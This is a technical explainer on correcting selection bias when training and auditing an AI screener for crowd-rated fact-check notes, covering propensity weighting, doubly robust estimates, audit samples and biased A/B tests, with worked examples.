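Exploration gives an operator ratings for every framing, but in very unequal numbers. With 10% exploration, raters in the gas-stove example saw 2,800 official-source notes, 100 missing-context notes and 100 partial concessions, so a plain average of their ratings mostly reflects official-source notes. Inverse-propensity weighting compensates by weighting each rating in inverse proportion to its candidate's propensity, the probability that the candidate reached raters. The method comes from survey sampling, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) adapted it for systems that predict ratings.

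### The weighted average

Suppose a pool contains N candidates. Let y_i be 1 if raters on both sides would approve of candidate i and 0 if they would not, whether or not anyone ever rates it. Let p_i be its propensity, and let O_i be 1 if it reaches raters and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the pool's approval rate is

estimate = (1/N) · Σ O_i·y_i / p_i

Only the selection is random, so the average of this estimate over all possible selections is

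E[estimate] = (1/N) · Σ E[O_i]·y_i / p_i

= (1/N) · Σ p_i·y_i / p_i

= (1/N) · Σ y_i

The last line is the pool's true approval rate, so the estimate is unbiased. Cancelling p_i requires every p_i to be above zero, a condition statisticians call positivity. The proof uses only each candidate's own probability, so, as Schnabel and colleagues note, the selections may depend on one another, as they must when the number of places is fixed.

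In the gas-stove example, suppose that the generator wrote 3,000 drafts with each framing and that drafts with the same framing were equally likely to reach raters.

| | Official source | Missing context | Partial concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the pool | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Drafts that raters saw | 2,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Propensity | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Weight | 0.357 | 10 | 10 |
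| True approval rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Each rated note is weighted by one over its propensity, with the weights scaled to average 1 across the 3,000 rated notes. The unweighted average of the results is 0.602, while the pool's true average is 0.617. With the weights, each framing counts for a third of the total, and the expected average is 0.617.

This correction makes the estimate noisier, because two-thirds of the total weight now rests on 200 notes. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

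effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 3,000² / 20,357 ≈ 442

The 3,000 weighted notes give about as much information about the pool as 442 equally weighted ones. Weighting raises the standard error from 0.009 to 0.023, which is larger than the 0.015 bias it removes. For a single round, the plain average is the better estimate. More ratings reduce the noise in both averages but not the bias in the plain one, and with two rounds the weighted average is already slightly better.

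The bias can be much larger when selection depends strongly on quality. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on a complete table of film ratings, partly real and partly filled in by a model. They revealed 5% of the ratings, with a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star rating, and compared two flawed prediction systems. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. The second made the same number of mistakes with four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026. The plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which made the worse system look much better. The weighted estimates matched both true values to three decimal places.

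### Clipping, self-normalization and doubly robust estimates

The simplest way to reduce the noise is clipping, which raises every propensity below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.1, the weight on the two rare framings falls from 10 to 3.33. An error bound in *Recommendations as Treatments* suggests that overestimating small propensities this way can be worthwhile if it reduces the noise more than it adds bias. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) still described clipping as a widely used improvement.

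Clipping alone would make the estimate far too low, at 0.339, because it removes most of the weight on the rare framings while the formula still divides by the size of the whole pool. Self-normalization fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead. The clipped estimate then averages 0.610, between the plain and fully weighted values.

| | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error | Effective sample size |
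|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.602 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 3,000 |
| Full weights | 0.617 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 442 |
| Clipped at 0.1, self-normalized | 0.610 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 1,077 |

For one round of data, the clipped version has the lowest total error by a small margin. The best floor depends on the amount of data, so an operator who pools many rounds should lower it.

Self-normalization also protects against chance variation in which drafts are selected. Suppose a separate random draw decides whether each draft reaches raters, and 115 partial concessions get through instead of the expected 100. The original formula counts the surplus as extra approval and gives 0.652 on average, while the self-normalized version gives 0.621. Self-normalization introduces a small bias, which shrinks as data accumulate. The choice of formula matters for measuring a screener but not for training one, because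 dividing every model's loss by the same number doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

A doubly robust estimate uses the screener's own predictions as well. It starts with a prediction q_i for every candidate in the pool, rated or not, then adds a weighted correction based on the errors that the ratings reveal:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [ q_i + O_i·(y_i − q_i) / p_i ]

The screener's first estimates of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.45 average 0.537. The ratings differ from these estimates by −0.02, +0.01 and +0.25, an average of +0.08 when each framing counts equally. Adding this correction gives 0.617. The method is called doubly robust because, as *PUID* (2026) explains, its estimate approaches the truth if either the predictions or the propensities are correct.

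When each draft is selected by a separate random draw, the original formula has a standard error of 0.037. The doubly robust estimate reduces this to 0.024, even though the screener predicts ratings for partial concessions poorly. Self-normalization reduces it to 0.022 without using any predictions. Better predictions would help only slightly, because most of the remaining noise comes from how few notes with the rare framings were rated. The doubly robust estimate is more useful when the screener can predict large differences between notes with the same framing.

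### When weighting changes nothing

An operator can also use the weights in training by multiplying each rating's loss by its weight. In some cases, this does not change the resulting screener.

Suppose the screener has a separate estimate for each framing and fits it by least squares. For a framing with true approval rate r, weight w and estimate a, the expected loss is

w · [ r·(1 − a)² + (1 − r)·a² ]

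This is lowest at a = r for any positive w, because multiplying a curve by a positive number changes its steepness but doesn't move its lowest point. Hardt's result about common support, described earlier, relies on the same fact. In the gas-stove example, exploration raised the estimate for partial concessions to 0.66, and weighting the ratings by framing would not have changed that figure.

Weighting matters when the model can't fit every framing accurately. Suppose the screener can't distinguish official-source notes from partial concessions and gives both the same estimate. Without weights, the shared estimate is 0.603, because official-source notes supply 28 times as many of the new ratings. With weights, it is 0.65, which is closer to the true rate for partial concessions (0.70) but further from the true rate for official-source notes (0.60). Neither estimate is right for both framings,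 and weighting only changes how the error is divided between them.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. If the model can represent the truth, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor, even when the training data have a very different mix from the cases of interest. This guarantee no longer holds when the model can't represent the truth, and weighted fitting is then the best choice in some of the worst cases.

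The formula for the remaining error also shows that the lopsided data are a problem with or without weights. For a screener with one estimate per framing, the error over the whole pool is 6.8 times as large as it would be if raters had seen 1,000 notes with each framing. Dividing 3,000 by 6.8 gives about 442, the same as the effective sample size. Raters saw only 200 notes with the rare framings, and no method of fitting can recover the information missing as a result.

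Large neural networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors for the weights to redistribute. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a strong effect early in training, which later faded. For most weight ratios tested, between 256:1 and 1:256, the weighted and unweighted networks eventually became indistinguishable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same with image classifiers after several hundred passes through the data. The result of fine-tuning a language model on weighted ratings may therefore depend mainly on when training stops.

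A penalty on the size of the model's parameters restores some of the weights' influence, because a heavily weighted rating can better counteract the penalty. This could be a problem in the Community Notes scoring formula, which has nearly the same form as the rating model that Schnabel and colleagues trained with weights. By Laprevotte's shrinkage formula, a note with ten ratings and an average surplus of 0.5 scores 0.26. If each rating had a weight of 10 and the penalty stayed the same, the note would score 0.46 and pass the threshold of 0.40, even though only ten people had rated it. Such weights should therefore be used to train and evaluate the screener, but not in the formula that determines what the public sees.

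### Finding the propensity of a generated text

Schnabel and colleagues distinguish an experimental setting, where the system controls what people see and so the propensities are known, from an observational one, where people choose for themselves and the propensities must be estimated. A screener's own selections belong to the experimental setting, but the operator has to record the propensities at the time of selection.

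Propensities are easy to calculate for a simple lottery. Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts and ten can go to raters. If the operator sends the nine with the highest scores plus one drawn at random from the other 91, the nine have a propensity of 1 and the rest have a propensity of 1/91. These ten drafts are a poor basis for estimating the average quality of all 100, because the random draft gets 91 times the weight of each of the others and the effective sample size is only 1.2. Sending five top drafts and five random ones raises the effective sample size to 5.5. The operator can also narrow the pool first, for example by removing drafts that fail an accuracy check, so that fewer ratings go to estimating the quality of drafts that nobody would use.

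When the system samples drafts by exponentiated scores or by Thompson sampling, a draft's chance of being among the top ten usually has no simple formula. The operator can estimate it without raters by repeating the selection 10,000 times with the same drafts and scores and counting how often each draft is selected. A draft with a propensity of 0.1% would be selected about ten times, give or take three, so its weight would be uncertain by about a third.

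The same method would work for Supernotes, where randomly sampling jurors and ratings gives close competitors some chance of winning. Drafts with clearly low ratings from the simulated jury would never win, however many times the selection was repeated, so their propensities would be effectively zero.

Every refit changes the scores and therefore the propensities. An operator who pools ratings from several rounds needs to weight each rating using the propensity from the round in which it was given. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) addresses the related problem of exposure that changes over time in recommender systems.

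Without such records, researchers often infer propensities from popularity, assuming that an item with many interactions probably had a lot of exposure. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a simple power law is common, but choosing suitable propensities remains a major challenge. Popularity would be a particularly bad guide for a screener. New drafts have no history, and a note may have many ratings because the screener favoured it, raters liked it, or both.

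### Weighting by framing or meaning

With generated text, almost every candidate is unique, so weights based on individual texts can become enormous. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) reports experiments in which the variance of the ordinary weighted estimate grew more than 300-fold when the number of options rose from 10 to 5,000 with the sample size fixed. Doubly robust estimates also got worse.

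They solve this by weighting on a feature that many options share, such as a film's genre. For notes, the feature could be the framing. The weight is then the framing's share in the target mix divided by its share among the notes that raters saw. This calculation gave the weights of 0.357 and 10 in the gas-stove example.

This approach can produce estimates for options that nobody has tried. Saito and Joachims give a toy example with three options, one of which the old system never showed and the new system would show 20% of the time. If each option gets its own weight, the weight for that option is undefined and another option's weight is 4. But each option can have any of the same three features, in different proportions, and the weights for the features range from 0.55 to 1.5. If the features account for everything that affects the outcome, the feature-weighted estimate is unbiased.

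That is a strong assumption, which they call "no direct effect". For notes, it means that the particular text raters saw doesn't affect their ratings once the framing and the post are known. Suppose the screener sends the 2,800 official-source drafts with the highest scores and rejects the other 200. Weighting by framing treats the rejected drafts as equally good. If only 30% of them would win approval, the true approval rate for the framing is 0.58, but the estimate stays at 0.60. The error is small because the screener rejected few drafts. If it had sent only the highest-scoring 1%, the estimate could be far too high.

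Saito and Joachims show that the bias depends on how much the outcome varies among texts with the same feature, how well the feature identifies the individual text, and how different the old and new selection rules are. A finer feature reduces the bias but increases the variance, and accepting a little bias often gives a more accurate estimate. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) adds predicted outcomes to this method, which makes it unbiased under weaker assumptions.

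*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the categories from the inner layers of a model trained to predict the outcome, instead of having people define them. This would be convenient for a screener, but risky because a network that hasn't learned to distinguish partial concessions from official-source notes would give them the same weight.

In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to text from language models. They choose prompts for writing personalised film descriptions, using past feedback on descriptions from an older system. They calculate how likely the old system was to write something similar to a given sentence, rather than that exact sentence, by generating many sentences with the old system and averaging their similarity to the given one. They report a fivefold increase in performance in their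 test with a full language model.

Their version of positivity is weaker, since the old system only needs some chance of producing a similar sentence. An operator could estimate that chance for a screener by running the old generator and screener repeatedly on the same post and counting how often a similar note came out. The result would depend on how broadly the operator defined "similar". Because embeddings separate framings poorly, a broad definition could count official-source notes as evidence about partial concessions. The weights would then look safe even though raters had never seen a partial concession.

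### Raters who choose what to rate

A rating exists only if the screener shows the note and somebody decides to rate it. The propensity of a rating is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(rating exists) = P(note reaches the rater) × P(rater rates it, once shown)

The operator can record the first probability but has to estimate the second. In the earlier example, 60% of contributors would approve a note, but 75% of its volunteered ratings are favourable. This would happen if supporters rated it 20% of the time and opponents 10%. If the operator knew these rates, it could correct the ratings exactly by giving supporters' ratings a weight of 5 and opponents' a weight of 10. A hundred ratings would then have weighted totals of 375 in favour and 250 against, or 60% in favour.

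Schnabel and colleagues estimate such rates in two ways. One uses Bayes' rule:

P(rated | opinion) = P(opinion | rated) · P(rated) / P(opinion)

In the example, 16% of contributors rate the note, so the result for supporters is 0.75 × 0.16 / 0.60 = 0.20. But for a new note, the operator doesn't know P(opinion), the share of all contributors who would approve. The operator has to estimate it from a small random sample, then assume that the relationship between liking and rating is the same for other notes. The ratings that X solicits from contributors could approximate such a sample.

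The other way to estimate propensities is to predict who rates what from known characteristics of the rater and the item. For notes, these might include the rater factor, past activity and the topic. This method requires no random sample, but it works only if the known characteristics account for the link between people's opinions and their decisions to rate.

Both ways of estimating propensities reduced error on real data. Yahoo had collected more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users chose themselves, and a test set in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities using Bayes' rule and 5% of the random ratings, which reduced the mean squared error on the rest from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller experiment, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had looked at in a simulated shop and 16 random ones. Propensities were predicted from characteristics,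 and the error fell less, from 1.20 to 1.09.

*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes later methods that use a small set of random ratings to correct the propensities or predictions learned from biased ratings. These methods would suit a platform that can collect random ratings on only a few notes.

If an unrecorded factor affects both whether people rate and what they think, such as a link that supporters pass around, even well-fitted propensities will be wrong. Some researchers therefore assume a limit on the error and calculate the range of possible results, as *PUID* describes. In the example with 75 favourable and 25 unfavourable ratings, if each weight could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.5, the estimated approval rate could be from 40% to 77%.

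### When raters' standards change

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that y_i doesn't depend on how often raters see candidates of that kind. Suppose a long run of official-source notes has taught raters to expect a link, so they now approve 55% of partial concessions instead of 70%. With correct propensities, the weighted average converges to 0.567, the average of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55. This correctly estimates what raters think now. The operator can't recover the old rate of 0.70 by reweighting these ratings, because none of them reflect the old standard.

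### When the propensity is zero

If the screener uses a hard cut-off and there is no exploration, the rejected candidates have a propensity of zero and no rating exists to weight. In the gas-stove example with only official-source notes on display, the three methods fill this gap in different ways, though the true average is 0.617 throughout:

| Method | Average estimate | What it assumes about the unseen framings |
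|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.20 | Nobody would approve them |
| Self-normalized | 0.60 | They are as good as official-source notes |
| Doubly robust | 0.53 | The screener's predictions for them are right |

The self-normalized estimate is close only because the rate for official source happens to be near the middle of the three. The doubly robust estimate relies on the predicted 0.45 for partial concessions, which is the mistake the operator is trying to find.

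De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, and propose treating consistent rejection as evidence about the outcome. If a case had less than a 5% chance of passing, they add it to the training data with the outcome the experts predicted. They can then correct the remaining imbalance with inverse-propensity weights. This can make sense when knowledgeable people made the decisions, but if a screener made them, the same step would label every partial concession a failure and train the next screener to repeat the mistake.

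Lenders have long used reject inference, a family of methods that fill in outcomes for applicants who never got a loan. One version extrapolates from accepted applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) found that extrapolation could produce smaller differences in predictions between social groups than reweighting did. The paper assumes that the recorded features explain any link between the lender's decision and repayment. Extrapolation also depends on the model being right about cases unlike those it learned from.

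### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues consider how bad the missing outcomes could be instead of guessing them. Their method, robust repeated risk minimization, requires a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each rejected case's chance of a positive outcome. The limits can differ from case to case, and if the operator knows nothing, they are 0 and 1.

For a case x whose true chance of a positive outcome is c, the expected loss is

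ℓ(x, 0; θ) + c·Δ, where Δ = ℓ(x, 1; θ) − ℓ(x, 0; θ)

Here ℓ(x, 1; θ) is the loss if the outcome turns out positive and ℓ(x, 0; θ) is the loss if it doesn't. The expected loss is a straight line in c, so its highest value between the limits is always at l or u. Taking the larger of the two would create a kink in the loss, so Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth function that is always slightly above both:

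worst-case loss = ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(e^(l·Δ) + e^(u·Δ))

In each round, the operator uses the ordinary loss for accepted cases and this one for rejected cases, then refits the model on both.

The method largely repairs the earlier counterexample, in which ordinary retraining drove the parameter to its maximum of 5. With limits of 0 and 1 for the rejected nine-tenths, the slope of the total loss is 1.9·σ(θ) − 1, which is zero at θ = 0.105, close to the best value of 0. If the operator also knew that at least half of the rejected cases were positive, the refit would give exactly 0. Even without outside knowledge, the model's predicted chance for a rejected case rises from 27% to 47%, instead of falling to 0.7%. The model still rejects these cases, but their scores are now borderline, so score-based exploration could reach them.

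The method also comes with a guarantee about repeated retraining. Suppose that with complete data, each refit would shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor of η, which is the quantity εL/γ from Perdomo and colleagues' theorem and must be below 1. Let κ be the largest possible distance between the robust refit and the refit with complete data in any one round. Each round then adds an error of at most κ, and earlier errors shrink by η each time, so the total can't exceed κ + ηκ + η²κ and so on. In the long run,

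distance from the stable model ≤ κ / (1 − η)

With κ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 if η is 0.5 and 1.0 if η is 0.9. The theorem shows only that the model eventually stays within this distance, not that it converges.

For logistic regression, the bound on κ is proportional to the share of cases the model rejects times the average gap between the limits u and l for those cases. A screener that rejects 99 drafts out of 100 therefore needs narrow limits. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow them by assuming that similar cases have similar chances. If the chance can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance, and a rejected case is one unit away from an accepted case with a chance of 0.60, then the rejected case's chance must be between 0.45 and 0.75. As the model accepts different cases over many rounds, the limits can only get tighter.

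### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending based on US credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, a logistic regression model scored 100,000 applicants and accepted those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. Each applicant's credit score then rose or fell depending on their true chance of repaying and the model's prediction. The training loss included a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently. They used a comparison model with access to every outcome to find the stable solution.

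Robust retraining ended 0.212 from that solution, closer than any other method without access to the missing outcomes, and its loss was close to that of the comparison model. By the end, its lower and upper limits on rejected applicants' chances of repayment averaged 0.16 and 0.24, a range of eight percentage points. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and adding data from the previous two rounds made almost no difference because the earlier models had rejected much the same people.

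The doubly robust method diverged, with a very high loss. It needs a propensity for each applicant, but a hard cut-off makes the true propensity either 0 or 1, so Valdrighi and colleagues used the model's predicted chance of repayment instead. They suggest that the method may have failed because its assumptions don't hold under a cut-off. Its training targets can also fall below 0 or above 1. For an accepted applicant with a predicted chance of 0.5 and an estimated repayment rate of 0.6, the target is 1.4 if the applicant repays and −0.6 if not. For rejected applicants, the target is the uncorrected extrapolated rate.

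However, ending farther from the stable solution does not necessarily mean more harm. In versions with stronger feedback, a method that repeatedly fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions matched the comparison model's loss, even though it ended farther from the stable solution than robust retraining did.

The main runs also gave the robust method the true limit, 0.15, on how fast repayment chances change between similar applicants. Nobody can learn this limit from accepted cases alone, because populations that are identical above the cut-off can be completely different below it. Setting the limit 50% too high raised the final distance to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the guarantee no longer applied because some true repayment chances could lie outside the assumed range.

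They also estimated the limit from 2,000 applicants accepted at random and got 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The model ended 0.363 from the stable solution, although its loss rose by only 0.001. Even a method designed for missing outcomes therefore needs either some random acceptances or reliable outside knowledge.

Using it for a screener would also require the operator to keep the rejected drafts and describe them with features chosen so that notes with similar features get similar ratings. The guarantee depends on the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, which screeners do not meet.

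The method also might not show raters the right notes. Suppose the operator of the gas-stove screener discards the 20 old ratings of partial concessions and assumes only that their approval rate is within 15 points of the 0.60 for official-source notes, so between 0.45 and 0.75. Under the worst-case loss, the estimate for partial concessions is 0.59. That is much better than 0.45 but still just below the 0.60 for official-source notes, so a screener that always shows the framing with the highest estimate would still not show raters partial concessions.

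## How to tell whether the loop is distorting the screener

The gas-stove screener works well, judging by its own records. After 20 rounds it predicts that 60.2% of its notes will win approval from both sides, and about 60% do. To find the screener's mistake about partial concessions, the operator needs evidence that the loop doesn't produce by itself.

### Why figures on shown notes mislead

In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish the success rate among selected cases from the base rate, which is the share that would succeed if every case were selected. A selection method that works produces a success rate above the base rate. In the gas-stove pool, with equal numbers of each framing, the base rate is 61.7%. The screener's success rate is 60%, so choosing notes at random would do slightly better.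 The operator can't see this, because the base rate depends on notes that nobody rated.

The correlation between predictions and ratings tends to err in the other direction, making a good screener look poor. If raters see only notes with high predicted scores, those scores differ little and so explain little of the variation in ratings. Universities have the same problem with entrance exams, because they see later grades only for the students they admit. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it let in. Models that predict listeners' ratings of sound quality show a similar effect. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) reports that their correlation with real ratings changes markedly, and can fall, when the samples span only a narrow range of quality.

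### Correcting for the narrowed range

Psychologists call this range restriction, and the standard correction, which Pfaffel and colleagues attribute to Thorndike, is

ρ = (S/s)·r / √(1 + r²·(S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among shown notes, s is the standard deviation of their predicted scores, S is the standard deviation of predicted scores in the whole pool, and ρ is the estimated correlation for the pool. The operator knows S because the screener scores every draft, including the ones it rejects.

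If r is 0.30 and S is twice s, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√1.27, or about 0.53. Among shown notes, the predictions explain 0.30², or 9%, of the variance in ratings, and the other 91% is unexplained. Doubling the spread of the predictions quadruples the explained variance from 0.09 to 0.36. If the unexplained variance stays at 0.91, the total is 1.27, and the predictions explain 0.36/1.27, or 28%, of it. The corrected correlation is the square root of 0.28, or about 0.53.

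This calculation assumes that prediction and rating have a linear relationship that continues below the cut-off, and that ratings scatter equally around the line at every score. *Predictive validities* (2009) adds that the errors must be independent, and argues that corrected figures should not be trusted until someone tests these assumptions. It also criticises reports by the US testing organisation ETS for favouring corrections that raise a test's apparent validity over ones that lower it.

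The correction assumes a straight-line relationship between estimates and approval, which is doubtful for a screener. Suppose the gas-stove screener showed equal numbers of official-source and missing-context notes. Official-source notes have the higher estimate and the higher approval rate, so the correlation among shown notes is slightly positive, at 0.05. The correction raises it to 0.09, but the true correlation in the pool is −0.09, because raters prefer the framing with the lowest estimate. The correction gets the sign wrong because it extends the line from the shown notes to the rejected ones, where the screener's estimates are mistaken.

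Two other features of screeners complicate the correction. First, the formula applies when the screener's own score decides what raters see. X's Community Writer passes drafts through several more filters after ClaimOpinion, so an operator checking ClaimOpinion alone would need a second formula that also uses the later filters' scores. Second, yes-or-no verdicts can't scatter equally at every score, because they vary less when approval is nearly certain. For such outcomes, Pfaffel and colleagues fit a model to the selected cases, use it to fill in the missing outcomes many times at random, and average the results. In their simulations, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas and also estimated the base rate. But it too assumes that what holds among selected cases also holds among rejected ones.

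### Drawing an audit sample

An operator can avoid these assumptions with an audit sample, a set of candidates chosen at random and rated to check the screener. *Predictive validities* proposes the same for universities, which would give the test to a random sample of applicants, admit all of them and compare their scores with their results a year later. Letting chance decide who gets a place raises an ethical question, but sending some random drafts to raters is much easier to defend.

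The operator has to draw the audit notes at random before applying any filter it wants to check, such as the Community Writer's rejectors. Raters should not know which notes belong to the audit. The operator should choose the raters at random too, because volunteers who seek out a note may be unusually keen on it. Audit notes and ordinary notes need similar numbers of ratings, because the scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

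For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of notes needed to measure an approval rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/d²

This is largest at p = 0.5, so that value is safe for planning. The table assumes ten ratings per note and compares the total with the 30,000 ratings available per round in the running example.

| Margin | Notes | Ratings | Share of one round's ratings |
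|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 970 | 3% |
| ±5 points | 385 | 3,850 | 13% |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 10,680 | 36% |

These figures apply to a single overall rate when each note is on a different post. A separate margin for each framing requires a full sample of each, so the operator should draw a fixed number of notes from each and reweight the results to match the pool.

Finding a large mistake takes far fewer notes than ranking two kinds of note with similar rates. If the true rate for partial concessions is 0.70, about 30 of them would give the operator an 80% chance of showing that the screener's estimate of 0.45 is too low. Showing that partial concessions beat official source, whose rate of 0.60 is already well established, would take about 180.

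### Why the audit must stay out of training

If the screener trains on the audit ratings, it can memorize them. Its error on the audited drafts will then be lower than its error on new ones, so the audit is no longer a valid test. A milder version of the problem occurs when the training data contain a draft worded almost the same as an audited draft on the same post. The operator should therefore keep every draft on an audited post out of training, not just the audited drafts.

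Choosing between models on the audit sample also makes it unreliable for measuring the winner's accuracy. Suppose an operator tries 20 screeners that each predict 70% of verdicts correctly and keeps the one that does best on 385 audit notes. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 74% on those notes through luck, but about 70% on a fresh sample. The gap is smaller when the screeners are versions of the same model, because they make many of the same errors.

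The operator should train the screener on ratings from exploration and keep the current audit ratings for testing it. Audit ratings are also useful for training, because they cover the candidates about which the screener has the least information, so the operator can add an old audit sample to the training data once a new one has replaced it.

### Estimating feedback from three models

An audit measures what raters think now, but not how far the screener has shaped their opinions. Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback strength, β, from three successive models. Each refit adds the same stable part to β times the previous prediction, so the stable part cancels when one subtracts one round from the next:

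f₂ − f₁ = β·(f₁ − f₀)

Suppose the predictions for a candidate in three successive rounds are 0, 0.30 and 0.48. The calculation has three steps.

1. The changes are 0.30 and 0.18, so β = 0.18/0.30 = 0.6.
2. The stable part is f₁ − β·f₀ = 0.30.
3. Retraining will settle at 0.30/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

The operator therefore learns the end point after two refits instead of waiting for the predictions to converge. With many candidates, the operator calculates β by multiplying each candidate's two changes together, summing these products, and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes. If the operator applies a penalty δ to large predictions, they must multiply both this ratio and the stable part by 1 + δ. The operator can also calculate β separately for each framing to check whether feedback favours one of them.

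The method fails if the model doesn't move between the first two rounds, because the calculation then divides by zero. This would happen with the partial concessions that raters never see. If β is exactly 1, step 3 has no answer because no stable point exists. If β is above 1, step 3 gives a negative number, such as −1.5 when β is 1.2 and the stable part is 0.30. This number is a fixed point, but unpenalised retraining moves the model away from it, so an operator who wants a ranking should use the stable part itself.

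Outside events are a more common danger. Suppose news coverage raises the stable part from 0.30 to 0.35 just before the second refit. The third prediction becomes 0.53 instead of 0.48, so the method estimates β at 0.77 and predicts an end point of 1.29 instead of the correct 0.875. To check for drift, the operator could keep one screener in place for an extra round and see whether ratings of similar notes change anyway. Ratings might also change because raters are still reacting to an older screener, a delay that Hardt's basic formula leaves out.

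Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, but real refits are noisy. If each refit has a random error of 0.02, the estimate of β from this one candidate has a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over many candidates helps, but only while the model is still changing substantially between refits. Once it has stabilized, the remaining changes are mostly noise, and an upward error in one round tends to be followed by a fall in the next. If the true β were 0.6, the method would then estimate it as about −0.2. The method therefore works best soon after a large change to the screener.

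### When notes get unequal exposure

Ratings can also mislead because some notes have had more time to collect them. The field trial in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, shows how much this matters. Its 1,614 AI-written notes and the 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts date from November 2025 to January 2026 and received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

The AI writer did worse on the platform's own verdicts, with 13.1% of its notes earning helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human-written notes. But its notes also received fewer ratings, with a mean of 59.5 and a median of 22, compared with 109.9 and 51 for human-written notes. X lets AI writers work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human-written notes came before the AI-written ones.

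Under Laprevotte's shrinkage formula, this gap alone could decide whether a note passes. With the same average surplus of 0.5, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.36 and misses the threshold of 0.40, while one with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and passes.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the bridging scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, so that the same people judged each of its notes. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and the order reversed. AI-written notes had a mean score of 0.21, against 0.18 for human-written ones, a difference unlikely to be chance. The share with helpful status fell to about 2% for both because each note had far fewer ratings, and the remaining difference in that share was too small to be conclusive.

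Li and Bakker checked whether people who rate every note on a post are unusual. These people resembled other raters in leniency and political leaning, though they could still differ in patience or interest in the topic. A second check compared human-written and AI-written notes that had at least 30 ratings, and the two groups earned helpful status about equally often (27.9% and 27.0%). This comparison is harder to interpret because 64% of the human-written notes met the minimum, but only 42% of the AI-written ones did. If better notes attract more ratings, the minimum removed more weak notes from the AI-written group.

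A screener retrained on these data to predict helpful status could therefore learn to score AI-written notes lower for their style, when the real problem was that they arrived late.

### Comparing two screeners

An A/B test that randomly assigns posts to an old or a new screener gives a biased comparison if both retrain on the same pool of ratings, because each screener benefits from data the other collected. A/B tests on video platforms can have the same problem, which *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls symbiosis bias.

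In the gas-stove example, this can reverse the result. Screener A always shows the framing with the highest estimate, while screener B reserves 10% of its places for notes drawn evenly from all three framings. B's exploration reveals that partial concessions do well, and with pooled ratings A learns this too. These are the approval rates once the ratings have come in:

| | Screener A | Screener B | Apparent winner |
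|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 70.0% | 69.2% | A |
| Separate training data | 60.0% | 69.2% | B |

An operator who trusted the pooled test would deploy A everywhere and end exploration. A would keep what it had already learned from B, but nothing would correct any new errors it made.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, show that when two algorithms share data, the worse one wins the comparison if its flaw is exploring too little, but not if its flaw is exploring too much. In their model, a learner that never explores keeps losing reward at a steady rate when it runs alone, but its total loss stays bounded when it shares data with one that explores. They suggest that operators watch overall results while gradually extending a test. If results get worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, it is probably the worse algorithm.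 For notes, the operator would have to rule out other causes of a decline, such as a week of unusually divisive news.

The direct remedy is to train each screener only on ratings of its own selections. Brennan and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommendation methods. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated how often users took up a method's recommendations nearly tenfold. Separate training data reduced the error for the pairs of methods they compared. But it also left each method with less data to learn from, which created a smaller bias, especially when the groups were unequal in size. They cite a simple fix, which is to compare two groups of equal size and exclude everyone else from the analysis.

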